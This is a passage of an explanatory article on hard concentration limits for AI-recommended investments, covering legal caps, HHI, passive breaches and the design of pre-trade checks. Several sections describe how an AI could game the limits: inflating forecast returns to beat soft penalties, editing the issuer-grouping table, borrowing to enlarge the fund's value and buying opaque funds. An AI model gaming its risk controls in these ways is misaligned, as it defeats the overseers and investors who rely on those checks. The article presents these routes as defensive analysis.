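# Hard risk limits on AI-recommended investments: concentration caps, authority bounds and approval

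## Risk mandates and AI recommendations: the background

A hard risk limit caps what an investment portfolio may hold or what someone trading for it may do. It blocks any trade that would exceed the cap, whereas a softer limit only triggers a warning. Funds and banks placed hard limits on human traders long before they used artificial intelligence (AI). Trade recommendations may now come from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model can analyze a company, propose how to divide a fund's money and write a fluent case for the proposal. Some models can also place the trade.

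Investors describe a portfolio by its weights. A holding's weight is its value divided by the portfolio's total value, so $10 million of one company's shares in a $100 million fund has a weight of 0.10, or 10%. The full set of weights, which sums to 1, is called an allocation.

Exposure is a wider measure than weight. It is the amount a portfolio stands to gain or lose, directly or through derivatives, on one issuer (the company or government behind a security), one sector or one counterparty (the other side of a contract). Suppose the fund with $10 million of shares also signs a swap, a contract under which a bank pays it the gains, and charges it the losses, on another $4 million of the same shares. The shares still have a weight of 10%, but the fund's exposure to the company is $14 million.

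Portfolio weights can also change when nobody trades. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* gives the example of an executive whose £1 million portfolio includes £250,000 of shares in the executive's own employer, and an AI instructed to keep those shares below 25%. When the executive moves £200,000 of cash to an outside account, the shares make up about 31% of what remains, so the AI sells some.

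### The mandate and the people behind it

A risk mandate is the agreed, written statement of what a portfolio may hold and how much risk it may take. It is usually an investment policy statement. *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), a guide from CFA Institute, the professional association for investment managers, sets out what such a statement should contain: who the investor is, who makes which decisions, the return the investor needs, the risk it can bear, and the constraints on holdings. For some funds, the law sets some of these constraints, including caps on holdings in a single issuer.

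The guide gives sample clauses and stresses that all of them are invented. One requires an endowment to keep at least 10% of its money in assets it can quickly turn into cash, because it expects to pay out up to 7% a year. Another bans borrowing to invest and derivatives that would have the same effect. A third caps certain loans to any one counterparty at 15%.

CFA Institute also says that agreeing on all this in writing beforehand gives people something steadier to follow in a market disruption, when they would otherwise react emotionally or on instinct. That reasoning applies less clearly to a well-argued recommendation made in normal market conditions, which puts a different sort of pressure on people than a crash does.

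In the sample statements, a board or its investment committee approves the policy, and the chief investment officer and staff carry it out. A risk and compliance officer measures and monitors the risks, and the custodian bank, which holds the assets, produces its own monthly accounts. Larger firms have a risk function, whose staff set and monitor limits and do not report to the people taking the risk. That separation is easy to lose: in one sample clause, the investment officer who runs the portfolio also certifies each month that it stayed within its ranges. The custodian's accounts are a better safeguard because they are independent of that officer.

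### From recommendation to trade

In the usual sequence, portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge the exposures, investment committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review the activity afterwards. This outline comes from *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a CFA Institute blog post that gives its author's opinion, not the institute's.

Suppose the $100 million fund may hold no more than 10% of its assets in any one issuer. It already holds $7 million of a company's shares, and an analyst recommends buying $4 million more with the fund's own cash. The portfolio manager, who answers for the fund's results, decides whether to act on the recommendation. The risk function assesses how the purchase would change the fund's exposures. The investment committee has to approve the trade if it changes the agreed allocation, but the manager can normally go ahead alone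 if the trade stays within the agreed ranges. A trader then turns the decision into an order, which names the security, the quantity and perhaps a price.

Before the order leaves for the market, software applies pre-trade checks. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for the wholesale markets, lists the common ones as price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the market, maximum order sizes, and position limits. A maximum order size of $5 million would allow this $4 million purchase, but a position limit would block it because, added to the existing $7 million, it would bring the holding to 11%.

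An order that passes goes to a broker or an exchange. The trader is responsible for its execution, chiefly the price the fund gets. Compliance or risk staff then run post-trade checks, comparing what the fund holds with what the mandate permits. These checks catch breaches that no test of an order can, such as a holding that grew past its cap because its price rose. They cannot undo a breach, so the mandate has to specify who acts and how fast. One sample clause in the 2010 guide gives the chief investment officer two business days to bring an asset class back into range.

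Monitoring has to cover the trading software too. The 2026 post cites Two Sigma Investments, an American fund manager that settled charges with the US securities regulator for $90 million in January 2025. The case involved no AI agent. One of the firm's researchers, who had access to the settings, had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

### Advising, drafting and trading alone

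An AI can enter this sequence at several points, which differ in how much humans still decide before its output reaches the market.

An advisory AI gives its recommendation to a person, who decides what to do and enters the order. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* describes a July 2026 research note about eight agents that classify the state of the economy and shift a portfolio's allocation to match. In a backtest, a rerun of roughly two decades of past markets, all eight beat a conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds on a risk-adjusted basis, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. A backtest is weak evidence when the agent is a language model, because its training text probably describes those decades.

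An AI that drafts prepares the order, and a person approves or rejects it. Ivy, an assistant for private investors from the start-up Podium Markets AI, works roughly like this. It analyses a customer's holdings across several brokers and proposes investments, but according to Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel* the customer must approve every purchase and sale.

An AI that trades by itself sends orders without a person approving each one. People still set its limits and watch the results, and they can switch it off. The 2026 CFA Institute post argues that the important decision then moves from the individual trade to the design of the system, and that a firm should approve the AI's risk limits through the same channels as its investment policy statement. This seems right, because if nobody reviews an order before it goes out, the limits are the only part of the mandate that can stop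 a bad order in time.

In practice, an AI that only drafts orders can come close to trading alone. A person who releases every order without reading it has stopped supervising, even if the procedure manual says otherwise. FMSB has a similar concern about traders who come to rely on AI summaries without applying their own judgement, and adds that traders can also rely too heavily on tools that don't use AI.

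### How far each role is in use

The broadest recent assessment is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It describes banks and broker-dealers giving their traders research assistants that provide advice, such as an agent that compares hedging strategies from several sources of market data. It also describes firms exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare execution instructions, which is drafting or close to it. The FSB found "little evidence at present" of generative AI (models that produce text and other content) trading fully autonomously.

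The FSB cites FMSB's review for that last finding, so the two count as one piece of evidence. FMSB drew its observations from discussions with its member firms, not from a survey, and those firms have some interest in reassuring regulators. Still, it gives a specific account, in which AI in trading mostly supplies inputs, such as price or volume forecasts, to larger systems that already run on fixed rules. The AI's output passes through separate controls on order size, price and position before it reaches the market.

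The definition of "fully autonomous" also matters. FMSB counts a system as less than fully autonomous if people supervise it and can step in. Ordinary trading algorithms meet that description, even though nobody approves their orders individually. So when Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* wrote of "fully autonomous trading algos" at the Dutch bank ING, it was not necessarily describing anything that FMSB's members would deny. Narrow algorithms have long been commonly used to place orders without individual approval, but institutions rarely give a language model that freedom along with a broad brief to choose investments.

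The most detailed counts come from the European Union's securities regulator. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which 728 firms responded and reported 836 uses of AI between them. Few of these touched investment decisions:

| Use of AI | Number reported, out of 836 |
|---|---|
| Portfolio risk management | 20 |
| Portfolio optimisation | 19 |
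| Algorithmic trading | 10 |
| High-frequency trading | 3 |
| Robo-advice (automated advice to customers) | 2 |

Together that makes 54, or about 6.5%. ESMA defines agents as language models with access to outside tools, such as the internet or a trading account. Agents made up 17% of all uses, mostly for internal work. In 5% of uses the human was "out of the loop", though ESMA does not say how many of those involved trading.

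These figures are shares of uses, not firms, and nearly half of the uses were still in development or on trial. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 responses. The survey was voluntary, and Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that ESMA cautioned that the results may not represent EU firms as a whole. The answers are also more than a year old, and AI agents change quickly.

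Newer reporting on institutions points the same way. In November 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders, who have a stake in the matter, expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. A few days later, *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) covered AI-driven execution at the asset manager Acadian, whose deputy investment chief described it as working with human oversight.

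Private investors have moved much faster. Mondaq reports that Robinhood, an American retail broker, says its customers have opened more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts since May. Moomoo, another trading platform, introduced agentic trading in April, and its US chief executive estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute some 20% of the brokerage's volume by the end of the year. The forecast comes from someone selling the service, and an open account may hold very little money, but AI is trading by itself at some scale.

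Several of these services have built-in limits. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* describes ring-fenced agent accounts at Robinhood and accounts at the crypto exchange Bybit that separate an agent's activity from the customer's main balance. The broker ThinkMarkets has an agent that can place trades but cannot touch client funds. A separate account is a crude limit, but it works without anyone having to judge the agent's reasons for a trade.

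Researchers have gone further still, at least in published studies. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed 185 studies up to the end of September 2026 and found 80 that turned a language model's output into trades and tested the results in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs. The survey is a guide to what people are trying to build, but it provides little evidence about what firms run with clients' money.

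### A $100 million fund and an 18% recommendation

The $100 million fund described earlier has a mandate that caps exposure to any one issuer at 10%. Its AI now recommends putting 18%, or $18 million, into a single company, which is $8 million more than the mandate permits.

The AI supports the recommendation with a good memo, which forecasts the company's cash flow under several scenarios, compares the company with its rivals, and answers the objections a sceptical committee would likely raise. The portfolio manager reads the memo twice and cannot find a mistake.

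The cap limits both losses and gains. If the shares fall by half, the fund loses $9 million at a weight of 18% and $5 million at 10%. If they rise by half, it gains the same amounts. Keeping to the cap therefore costs the fund's investors $4 million if the memo turns out to be right, assuming the other $8 million sits in cash.

The AI's role partly determines what happens next. If it only advises, the manager has to decide whether to take the idea to the committee. If it drafts, an order is already waiting with the memo attached, and releasing it takes one click. If it trades by itself, nobody reads the memo before the order goes out, so only a pre-trade check can stop it. That check uses the size of the order, the existing exposure and the value of the fund, but not the memo.

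There is a case for taking the memo into account, because the committee that set the 10% limit knew nothing about this company, and the memo contains many facts about it. But the system requesting approval for the trade also wrote the memo. Should the memo's quality affect whether the fund may make the trade?

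## Concentration limits and what they count

The 18% recommendation clearly breaks the fund's 10% cap, but most cases are less obvious. A fund may own a company's shares, its bonds, a swap on the shares, and units of another fund that holds more of the same shares. A pre-trade check has to combine these into one number to compare with the cap, so how that number is defined matters as much as the cap.

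### Four limits and their formulas

A concentration limit caps a fund's exposure to one issuer, sector or group, or caps a measure of how unevenly the fund's money is spread across its holdings. In the formulas below, V is the fund's value, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of its n holdings, and c, s, h and d are numbers set in the mandate.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Issuer cap | exposure to the issuer ÷ V ≤ c, for every issuer |
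| Sector cap | sum of exposures to the sector's issuers ÷ V ≤ s, for every sector |
| HHI ceiling | w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² ≤ h |
| Counterparty limit | loss if the counterparty failed ÷ V ≤ d, for every counterparty |

A sector cap limits a fund's total exposure to companies in the same sector, which an issuer cap does not. Four chip makers at 9% of the fund each would pass a 10% issuer cap, but together they make up 36% and would break a 30% sector cap.

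Suppose the fund has a swap with a bank on $4 million of shares, and the shares rise by 25%. The bank now owes the fund $1 million, so until it pays or hands over collateral, the fund's exposure to the bank under the counterparty limit is $1 million, or 1%. The fund's exposure to the company that issued the shares is now $5 million.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared weights of the fund's holdings. It equals 1 if the fund has a single holding and 1/n if it has n equal ones. Squaring gives large holdings more influence, so one holding of 20% adds as much to the index (0.04) as sixteen holdings of 5%. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal holdings that would produce the same HHI, so an HHI of 0.05 corresponds to 20 equal holdings.

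An HHI ceiling is a poor substitute for an issuer cap. If the $100 million fund put 18% into the AI's top recommendation and 1% into each of 82 other companies, its HHI would be only 0.041, which would pass any ceiling in common use. An issuer cap is a better substitute for an HHI ceiling. If no weight exceeds 10%, each squared weight is at most a tenth of the weight, so the HHI cannot exceed 0.10. An HHI ceiling of 0.12 therefore adds no constraint to a mandate that caps every holding at 10%.

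Researchers who test AI portfolios often use both. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, asked three language models to divide money among 16 exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade on an exchange) and set separate caps for each type of investor:

| Investor | HHI | Largest holding | Largest sector | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.12 | 25% | 30% | 6% |
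| Moderate | 0.18 | 35% | 40% | 10% |
| Aggressive | 0.25 | 45% | 50% | 14% |

There was also a cap on fees. The models' first drafts broke at least one cap in 67.2% of test cases, and in every conservative case. The prompts deliberately pushed the models towards fashionable bets, and the models were small or fairly old, so the rate is weak evidence of how a current model would handle an ordinary request. A simpler explanation for the conservative result is that very few portfolios satisfy all the caps at once.

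*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) used an HHI ceiling of 0.35 in a rising market, 0.28 in a falling one and 0.40 in a crisis. The crisis ceiling is the loosest so that the program can concentrate in defensive assets such as bonds. The HHI formula treats a large holding of government bonds the same as an equally large holding of one company's shares, so a mandate needs other limits to distinguish between them.

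A concentration limit has to specify whether cash counts as a holding. A fund with six holdings of 10% each and 40% in cash has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.22 if cash counts and 0.06 if it doesn't.

### Volatility, leverage and value at risk

Concentration is easy to confuse with other measures of risk, and an AI may well cite a good score on one of them in its memo as a reason to relax the concentration limit.

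Volatility is the standard deviation of a portfolio's returns, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. To calculate it, one multiplies the weights of each pair of holdings by their covariance (a measure of how much their returns move together), adds up the results and takes the square root. The HHI uses only the weights, not the covariances. If all holdings have the same volatility σ and move independently, the portfolio's volatility is σ × √HHI, so the two measures rise and fall together. Otherwise, one can be high while the other is low. For example, a fund with everything in one short-term government bond has an HHI of 1, the maximum, but hardly any volatility.

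Leverage is the total size of a fund's positions relative to the money its investors put in. A fund could invest equally in 100 companies and then double every position with derivatives. Its exposure to each company would be 2%, far below any issuer cap, but a 10% fall in the market would lose its investors 20% of their money. EU fund law therefore also caps a fund's overall exposure from derivatives at the net value of its portfolio.

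Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance of exceeding over a given period. If the fund's one-year VaR at the 99% level is $5 million, it should lose more than that in only one year out of a hundred. Suppose the fund lends $18 million to a company that has a 0.5% chance of failing within the year and would repay nothing if it failed. Because the chance of any loss is below 1%, the loan's VaR at the 99% level is zero. Its contribution to volatility, taken alone, is about 1.3% of the fund. Neither figure shows that the fund could lose $18 million in one event. An issuer cap would have prevented a loss that large, however unlikely it was.

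Bank regulators give much the same reason for exposure limits. *Large exposures*, an international banking standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, explains that the ordinary capital rules implicitly assume "infinitely granular portfolios", in which a bank has so many borrowers that no single one matters. The exposure limit is a simple backstop for cases where a single borrower does matter.

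### Three caps in law

The EU rule applies to UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities), the standard type of EU fund for the general public. The directive (EUR-Lex) limits a fund to investing 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. Member states may raise this limit to 10%, but holdings that each exceed 5% may then total no more than 40% of the fund's assets.

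A fund may also keep up to 20% of its assets on deposit with one bank. Its exposure to one counterparty through derivatives that don't pass through a clearing house may reach 10% if the counterparty is a bank and 5% otherwise. ESMA's online rulebook includes a further 20% cap on a fund's combined securities, deposits and derivative exposure with one institution. A fund with 9% of its assets in a bank's shares, 8% on deposit there and a 4% derivative exposure to it would meet each separate cap but break the combined one, because the total is 21%.

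Funds that copy a stock index can have a higher cap, because they couldn't otherwise copy an index that one company dominates. The cap can be 20% per issuer, or 35% for a single issuer in exceptional market conditions. A proposal that the European Commission published in December 2025 would extend the 20% cap to funds managed "by reference to" an index that ESMA recognises, according to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission proposes further changes to UCITS Directive* (2026). If that wording covers funds that only use an index as a benchmark, some of them could lawfully make the 18% purchase.

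The law firm expected the change to take effect in the third quarter of 2028 at the earliest, assuming the EU's institutions agreed a text by mid-2026. But EU finance ministers agreed only the key elements of their own negotiating position in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, so even 2028 may be optimistic.

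The American rule is looser. Under Section 5 of the Investment Company Act, a fund is "diversified" if at least 75% of its total assets consist of cash, government securities, securities of other funds, and other holdings that each amount to no more than 5% of the fund's assets and no more than 10% of the issuer's voting shares. A $4 million stake in a company worth $30 million would fail the voting-share condition, though it is only 4% of the $100 million fund.

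The other 25% has no issuer cap, so a diversified fund could put all of it into one company. The example fund could buy its $18 million of shares and still call itself diversified, if enough of the remaining $82 million qualified. The Act also permits non-diversified funds, so the test determines which funds count as diversified and does not forbid concentration. An American fund that wants a firm 10% cap has to write one into its mandate.

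The Basel limit uses a different denominator, the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank's exposure to one counterparty, or to a group of connected ones, may not exceed 25% of that capital, or 15% for exposures between the world's most systemically important banks. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $6 billion of Tier 1 capital could have an exposure of at most $1.5 billion to an ordinary borrower, or 1.5% of its assets. The limit is meant to let the bank survive a borrower's sudden failure. A fund's investors bear every loss directly, without a capital cushion, and its caps serve to spread those losses.

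All three rules are looser for government debt. Basel exempts it, the American test lets it fill the whole 75%, and the EU rule allows 35% per government. With special authorisation, an EU fund may hold only government debt, provided it holds at least six issues and none exceeds 30%. A program that enforces any of these caps must therefore identify the type of issuer.

### Portfolios on which the measures disagree

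The three portfolios below are fully invested in company shares, and the EU column assumes the member state has chosen the 10% option.

| Portfolio | Largest holding | Total of holdings above 5% | HHI | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 10%, twelve of 5% | 10% | 40% | 0.070 | Passes |
| Five of 9%, eleven of 5% | 9% | 45% | 0.068 | Fails |
| One of 18%, eighty-two of 1% | 18% | 18% | 0.041 | Fails |

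The portfolio with five holdings of 9% is less concentrated than the one with four of 10%, whether measured by largest holding or by HHI, but only the first breaks the EU rule. The 40% test counts only holdings above 5%, and counts each of them in full, so a holding that grows from 5% to 5.01% raises the total by 5.01 percentage points.

That threshold also means a small price change can make the passing portfolio breach the rule. If one of its twelve 5% holdings gains 1% and all other prices stay the same, its weight rises to about 5.05%, and the total of holdings above 5% jumps from 40% to about 45%. A portfolio that an AI had set exactly at the limit would probably breach the rule on its first day.

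The American test can be read in two ways. The statute limits what counts towards the 75% to "an amount not greater in value than 5 per centum" per issuer. If a 10% holding doesn't count at all, only 60% of the portfolio with four such holdings qualifies, and it fails. If the first 5% of each holding counts, 80% qualifies and it passes. A compliance lawyer has to choose the reading before a programmer writes the check. The AI shouldn't choose, because its trades depend on the answer.

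### The denominator and connected companies

A concentration cap on a fund that borrows can be a percentage of its total assets or its net assets. Suppose the fund has $100 million of its investors' money and borrows another $25 million to invest. A $12 million holding is then 9.6% of total assets, which is within a 10% cap, but 12% of net assets, which exceeds it. The American test uses total assets. If a mandate says only "10% of the fund", an AI can satisfy the cap by borrowing to make the fund bigger. Net assets are the safer choice for a cap on losses, because the investors have to repay the loan whatever happens to the shares.

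A concentration limit also has to define what counts as one issuer. Under the EU rule, companies included in the same consolidated accounts count as one issuer, although member states may allow a fund to hold up to 20% in a single group. In a $100 million fund, $7 million of a carmaker's shares and $4 million of bonds from its financing subsidiary therefore count as a single 11% holding. The American definition refers only to "any one issuer".

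Basel has the broadest grouping rule. Banks must treat two counterparties as connected if one controls the other or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. Owning more than half of the other's voting rights automatically counts as control. Trouble is more likely to spread if one company gets at least half its annual receipts from the other, if a supplier couldn't easily replace its main customer, or if both borrowers depend on the same source of income to repay their loans. A bank must look for such dependence wherever its exposure to one counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. It can avoid grouping companies on this basis by showing its supervisor that the dependent company could find other customers or funding in time.

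This rule follows real risks more closely than one based on accounts, but it is harder to program. Software can look up ownership, but someone has to judge whether a supplier could replace a customer and record the answer in a table that the check can use before the order arrives. If the AI proposing the trade also maintained that table, it could move a holding out of a group and satisfy the cap without reducing any risk.

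### Derivatives and funds within funds

The EU directive counts derivatives, including those embedded in other securities, towards its issuer limits according to their underlying assets. For the earlier fund that held both shares and a swap on them, the limit would therefore apply to the 14% exposure rather than the 10% weight. Member states may exempt index derivatives, which leaves a gap if one company makes up much of the index.

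Basel rules let a bank reduce its exposure to an issuer by offsetting a short position (one that gains when the price falls) against a long one in the same security. If the two positions are in different securities from that issuer, the short one must rank equally with the long one or below it in order of repayment. A short position in a company's senior bonds therefore doesn't offset a holding of its shares. In a bankruptcy, the shares could become worthless while the bonds kept much of their value, so the bank would lose on the shares and gain little on the short position.

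A hedge also creates an exposure to whoever sold it. If a bank holds another bank's bonds and buys insurance on them from a third bank, the Basel rule counts the insured amount as an exposure to the insurer instead of the bond issuer. A check that deleted the hedged exposure without adding it to the insurer's total would let an AI build up unlimited dependence on one insurer.

Funds that own other funds present a similar problem. Suppose the example fund holds 8% in one company directly and 20% in technology funds that each have 15% in the same company. The indirect holding is 0.20 × 15% = 3%, so the total is 11%. Counting holdings inside other funds is called look-through.

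The three bodies of law treat holdings in other funds differently. The American test counts other funds' securities toward the qualifying 75% and sets no issuer limit on them. EU law caps investment in any single fund at 10%, or 20% if the member state allows it, and lets member states waive the requirement to combine the underlying assets with direct holdings. Basel requires a bank to look through to an underlying asset whenever its share of that asset reaches 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital.

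The Basel rules also cover funds whose holdings a bank can't identify. If the bank's investment in such a fund exceeds that 0.25% threshold, it is assigned to an imaginary borrower called the "unknown client". All such investments share one 25% limit, which gives the bank a reason to find out what the funds hold. A mandate for an AI could use the same rule. Without it, the easiest way past an issuer cap is to buy a product whose contents nobody has entered into the system.

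Look-through also matters for the AI studies above. Kukreja and colleagues calculated HHI from ETF weights, and their list includes a fund that tracks large American companies and one that holds technology shares. The two funds own many of the same firms, so HHI understates the concentration of a portfolio split between them.

### Correlated holdings

Unconnected companies can lose value together because they depend on the same interest rate, commodity or wave of spending. Even perfect grouping and look-through do not capture this kind of concentration.

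A portfolio of 20 holdings of 5% each, in different companies, has an HHI of 0.05 and the same result under an issuer cap however closely the companies' returns are correlated. Its volatility does depend on correlation. If each holding has a volatility of 30% and the returns are independent, the portfolio's volatility is about 6.7%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means moving in perfect step, it is 27%, almost as high as for a single company. (The formula for n equal holdings with volatility σ and correlation ρ is σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).)

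The Basel limit makes no adjustment for the chance that unconnected counterparties default together. *Large Exposures Framework*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, lists this among the limit's weaknesses. Sector caps help if the companies that share a risk are in the same sector, but a chip maker, a landlord of data centres and an electricity company may all depend on the same customers despite being in different sectors.

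A volatility ceiling would catch some of these portfolios because its formula includes the covariances. But covariances have to be estimated from past prices, and correlations often rise in a crisis. An issuer cap needs no such estimate, which is a good reason to keep it and add a volatility ceiling, rather than let a low volatility estimate justify a larger holding.

### Passive breach

A passive breach occurs when price changes or withdrawals, rather than trades, push a holding over its limit. Suppose a $100 million fund has $10 million in one holding. If that holding doubles in value and the rest of the fund doesn't change, its weight rises from 10% to 20/110, or 18.2%. Its weight also reaches 18.2% if its own price doesn't change and everything else halves in value. If investors instead withdraw $20 million and the fund pays them out of cash, the holding's weight rises to 12.5%.

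A merger can have the same effect, turning separate 6% holdings in two companies into a single 12% holding. A change in the market's classification can also put a portfolio out of bounds. The mandate that Yıldız and colleagues tested requires at least 40% in shares in a rising market and allows at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed allocation can satisfy both rules.

A fund whose holding has doubled to 18.2% has slightly more in one company than the AI recommended buying, but the law treats that holding differently from the recommended purchase.

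In the EU, a fund may not buy assets that would take it over a cap. If it exceeds a cap for reasons beyond its control, it must prioritize getting back under the cap when it sells assets, while taking account of its investors' interests. The directive sets no fixed deadline. Forced selling can be expensive, and the reference to investors' interests gives the manager room to avoid selling at a very low price.

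American law is more lenient still, because a diversified fund keeps its status when changes in value push it outside the limits, as long as the mismatch is "neither wholly nor partly" the result of a purchase. For example, a fund might have 25% in one company and fifteen holdings of 5%. If the large holding doubles, it becomes 40% of the fund, and only 60% now qualifies. The fund can keep the whole position and remain diversified. It can also use spare cash to buy a small stake in an unrelated company, because that purchase doesn't cause the mismatch, but it loses its status if it buys more of the large holding.

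Basel makes no such allowance. The 25% limit applies "at all times", and a bank must report any breach immediately and correct it rapidly. A bank can breach the limit without lending more if its capital shrinks. An exposure of $1.4 billion is 23% of $6 billion in Tier 1 capital, but 28% if losses reduce that capital to $5 billion.

Because of these differences, a program should compare the exposure before and after each order, and block the order only if the exposure would end up above the cap and higher than it started. A simpler rule, which rejects any order that leaves a holding above 10%, would block some sales that reduce risk. For example, if the manager wanted to sell $5 million of the $20 million position, the holding would fall from 18.2% to 13.6%, but the simpler rule would block the sale because 13.6% is still above the cap.

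To determine how a breach arose, the program also needs a record of past trades, prices, withdrawals and mergers, because today's weights don't show the cause. Even with that record, an AI could exploit the lenient treatment of passive breaches by buying volatile shares up to 9.9% and keeping those that rise above the cap. Each purchase would comply, but the fund would still drift towards a few large positions. A mandate can prevent much of this by stopping purchases at a lower level, say 8%, or by setting a deadline for reducing any holding that outgrows the cap.

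Deciding whether to sell a holding requires more information than blocking a purchase. To bring the $20 million holding back to 10% of a $110 million fund, the program would have to sell $9 million and keep the proceeds in the fund. It can calculate that amount, but it can't determine from the weights whether selling today serves the investors. In the earlier example of the executive's shares, the AI sold after a mere cash transfer because its instructions didn't distinguish between causes. A fund's mandate should specify who decides on such a sale and by when. Until that person decides, the program can block further purchases of the holding and alert the risk function. The fund loses money if the price falls in the meantime, so the deadline should be short.

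## What makes a constraint hard

Mathematicians, trading desks and lawyers mean different things by a "hard" limit, so a limit that is hard in one sense may be soft in another. A 10% cap labelled hard in a mandate may still not stop the $18 million purchase.

### Three meanings of "hard"

In mathematics, a hard constraint narrows the set of permitted answers. Suppose the fund uses an optimiser, a program that searches for the allocation with the best score, such as the highest forecast return. With a hard 10% cap on any one company, the optimiser searches only the feasible set, meaning the allocations that satisfy every limit. An allocation with 18% in one company is outside that set, so the optimiser cannot choose it, however high its score.

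On a trading desk, a hard limit stops an action, and the person or system it binds cannot override it. An override lets one blocked action proceed without changing the limit. A soft limit lets the action go ahead, sometimes with a penalty. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, makes the same distinction. Its *Final Notice* (2024) on trading failures at Citigroup describes a hard block as one that an individual trader cannot override. Someone else, such as the head of risk, may still be able to override it, so a limit that is hard for a trader may not be hard for everyone.

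In law, a limit is hard if breaching it is unlawful. The EU's issuer caps are hard in this sense, but a directive cannot block an order before it reaches the exchange. Regulators enforce the caps by acting against the firm after a breach.

Suppose the $100 million fund also adopts an internal limit of 8% per issuer, which no law or contract requires. Depending on how the fund enforces each limit, the three senses can come apart:

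| Arrangement | Mathematical | Operational | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser excludes weights above 8%, but the manager can edit its output | Hard | Soft | Soft |
| The optimiser charges a penalty above 8%, and a pre-trade check blocks the order | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| A report the next morning lists breaches of the EU issuer cap | No optimiser | Soft | Hard |

Of these, only the pre-trade check would reliably stop an AI's order. A manager persuaded by the memo can replace the optimiser's answer with 18%, and the morning report arrives after the fund has bought the shares. Regulators can't fine a language model, so legal penalties deter only the people and firms that have money and licences to lose.

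### Why a penalty is not a limit

One common way to discourage concentration is to subtract a penalty from the optimiser's score. Let w be the weight of the company that the AI recommends, a the extra annual return that the AI claims per unit of weight, compared with the fund's other investments, and k the penalty per unit of weight above 10%. The optimiser then maximises

a × w − k × max(0, w − 0.10).

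Suppose k is 0.05 and the AI claims an extra return of 0.06. Each unit of weight above 10% adds 0.06 to the score and subtracts 0.05, for a net gain of 0.01. Moving from 10% to 18% raises the score by 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008, or $80,000 a year on a $100 million fund, so the optimiser breaches the cap. Because the net gain per unit never shrinks, it puts the whole fund into one company unless another limit prevents it.

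Under a hard cap of 10%, the optimiser maximises a × w, where a is the extra return the AI claims and w is the investment's share of the portfolio, with w no higher than 0.10. The resulting share is 10% whether the AI claims an extra return of 0.06 or 6.

| Extra return the AI claims | Weight with a penalty of 0.05 | Weight with a penalty of 0.07 | Weight under a hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
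| 0.06 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A penalty can reproduce the cap for any one forecast, as long as k is larger than a. Economists call the gain from loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price, and a penalty above the shadow price has the same effect as the limit. But the shadow price depends on the forecast, which the AI writes, so a high enough claimed return will exceed any finite penalty the risk function sets. This can happen even when the AI is honest, if its forecast is too optimistic.

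A penalty that grows with the square of the excess avoids the jump to 100%, but any positive claim pushes the weight above the cap, and bigger claims push it further. If the penalty is k × (w − 0.10)², the best weight exceeds the cap by a ÷ (2k), where a is the size of the claim. With k equal to 1, a claim of 0.06 produces a weight of 13%, and a claim of 0.16 produces the 18% that the AI recommended. This penalty may suit a preference, such as a mild wish to spread the money around, but it does not cap the loss from one company's failure.

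Some trading programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high reward. In the constrained version, designers also choose a second quantity and require its average to stay at or below a set level. Suppose this quantity is how many percentage points the largest holding is above 10% each day, and its average may not exceed 0.8. A program whose largest holding is 10% on nine days and 18% on the tenth meets this requirement exactly. To earn the most reward, it would exceed 10% on the days when its forecast was highest, so an optimistic forecast would again lead to a larger position.

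Setting the permitted average at zero doesn't guarantee that no breach will occur. It would if training met that requirement exactly, because the excess can't be negative and a single breach would raise the average above zero. But training usually meets it only approximately, and only in situations like those in the training data. Many of these methods also adjust a penalty during training and then let the finished program trade without any check, so a forecast outside the range it trained on could still produce a breach.

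### What the test takes as input

A pre-trade check avoids this weakness if its only inputs are the order, the fund's holdings, market prices and the limits. The memo is not an input, so its wording, length and accuracy cannot affect the result. An optimiser with a penalty still has the weakness because it takes the forecast as an input, and the forecast is the memo's argument reduced to a number.

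This independence is also easy to verify. An auditor can inspect the data the check receives, or submit the same order with a strong memo, a weak memo and no memo to confirm that the result doesn't change. Neither test requires the auditor to judge the company or predict how a language model will behave.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a design of this kind for an agent that trades on prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a given event happens. Ordinary code, separate from the model's prompt, applies five constraints:

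- a maximum size for each trade
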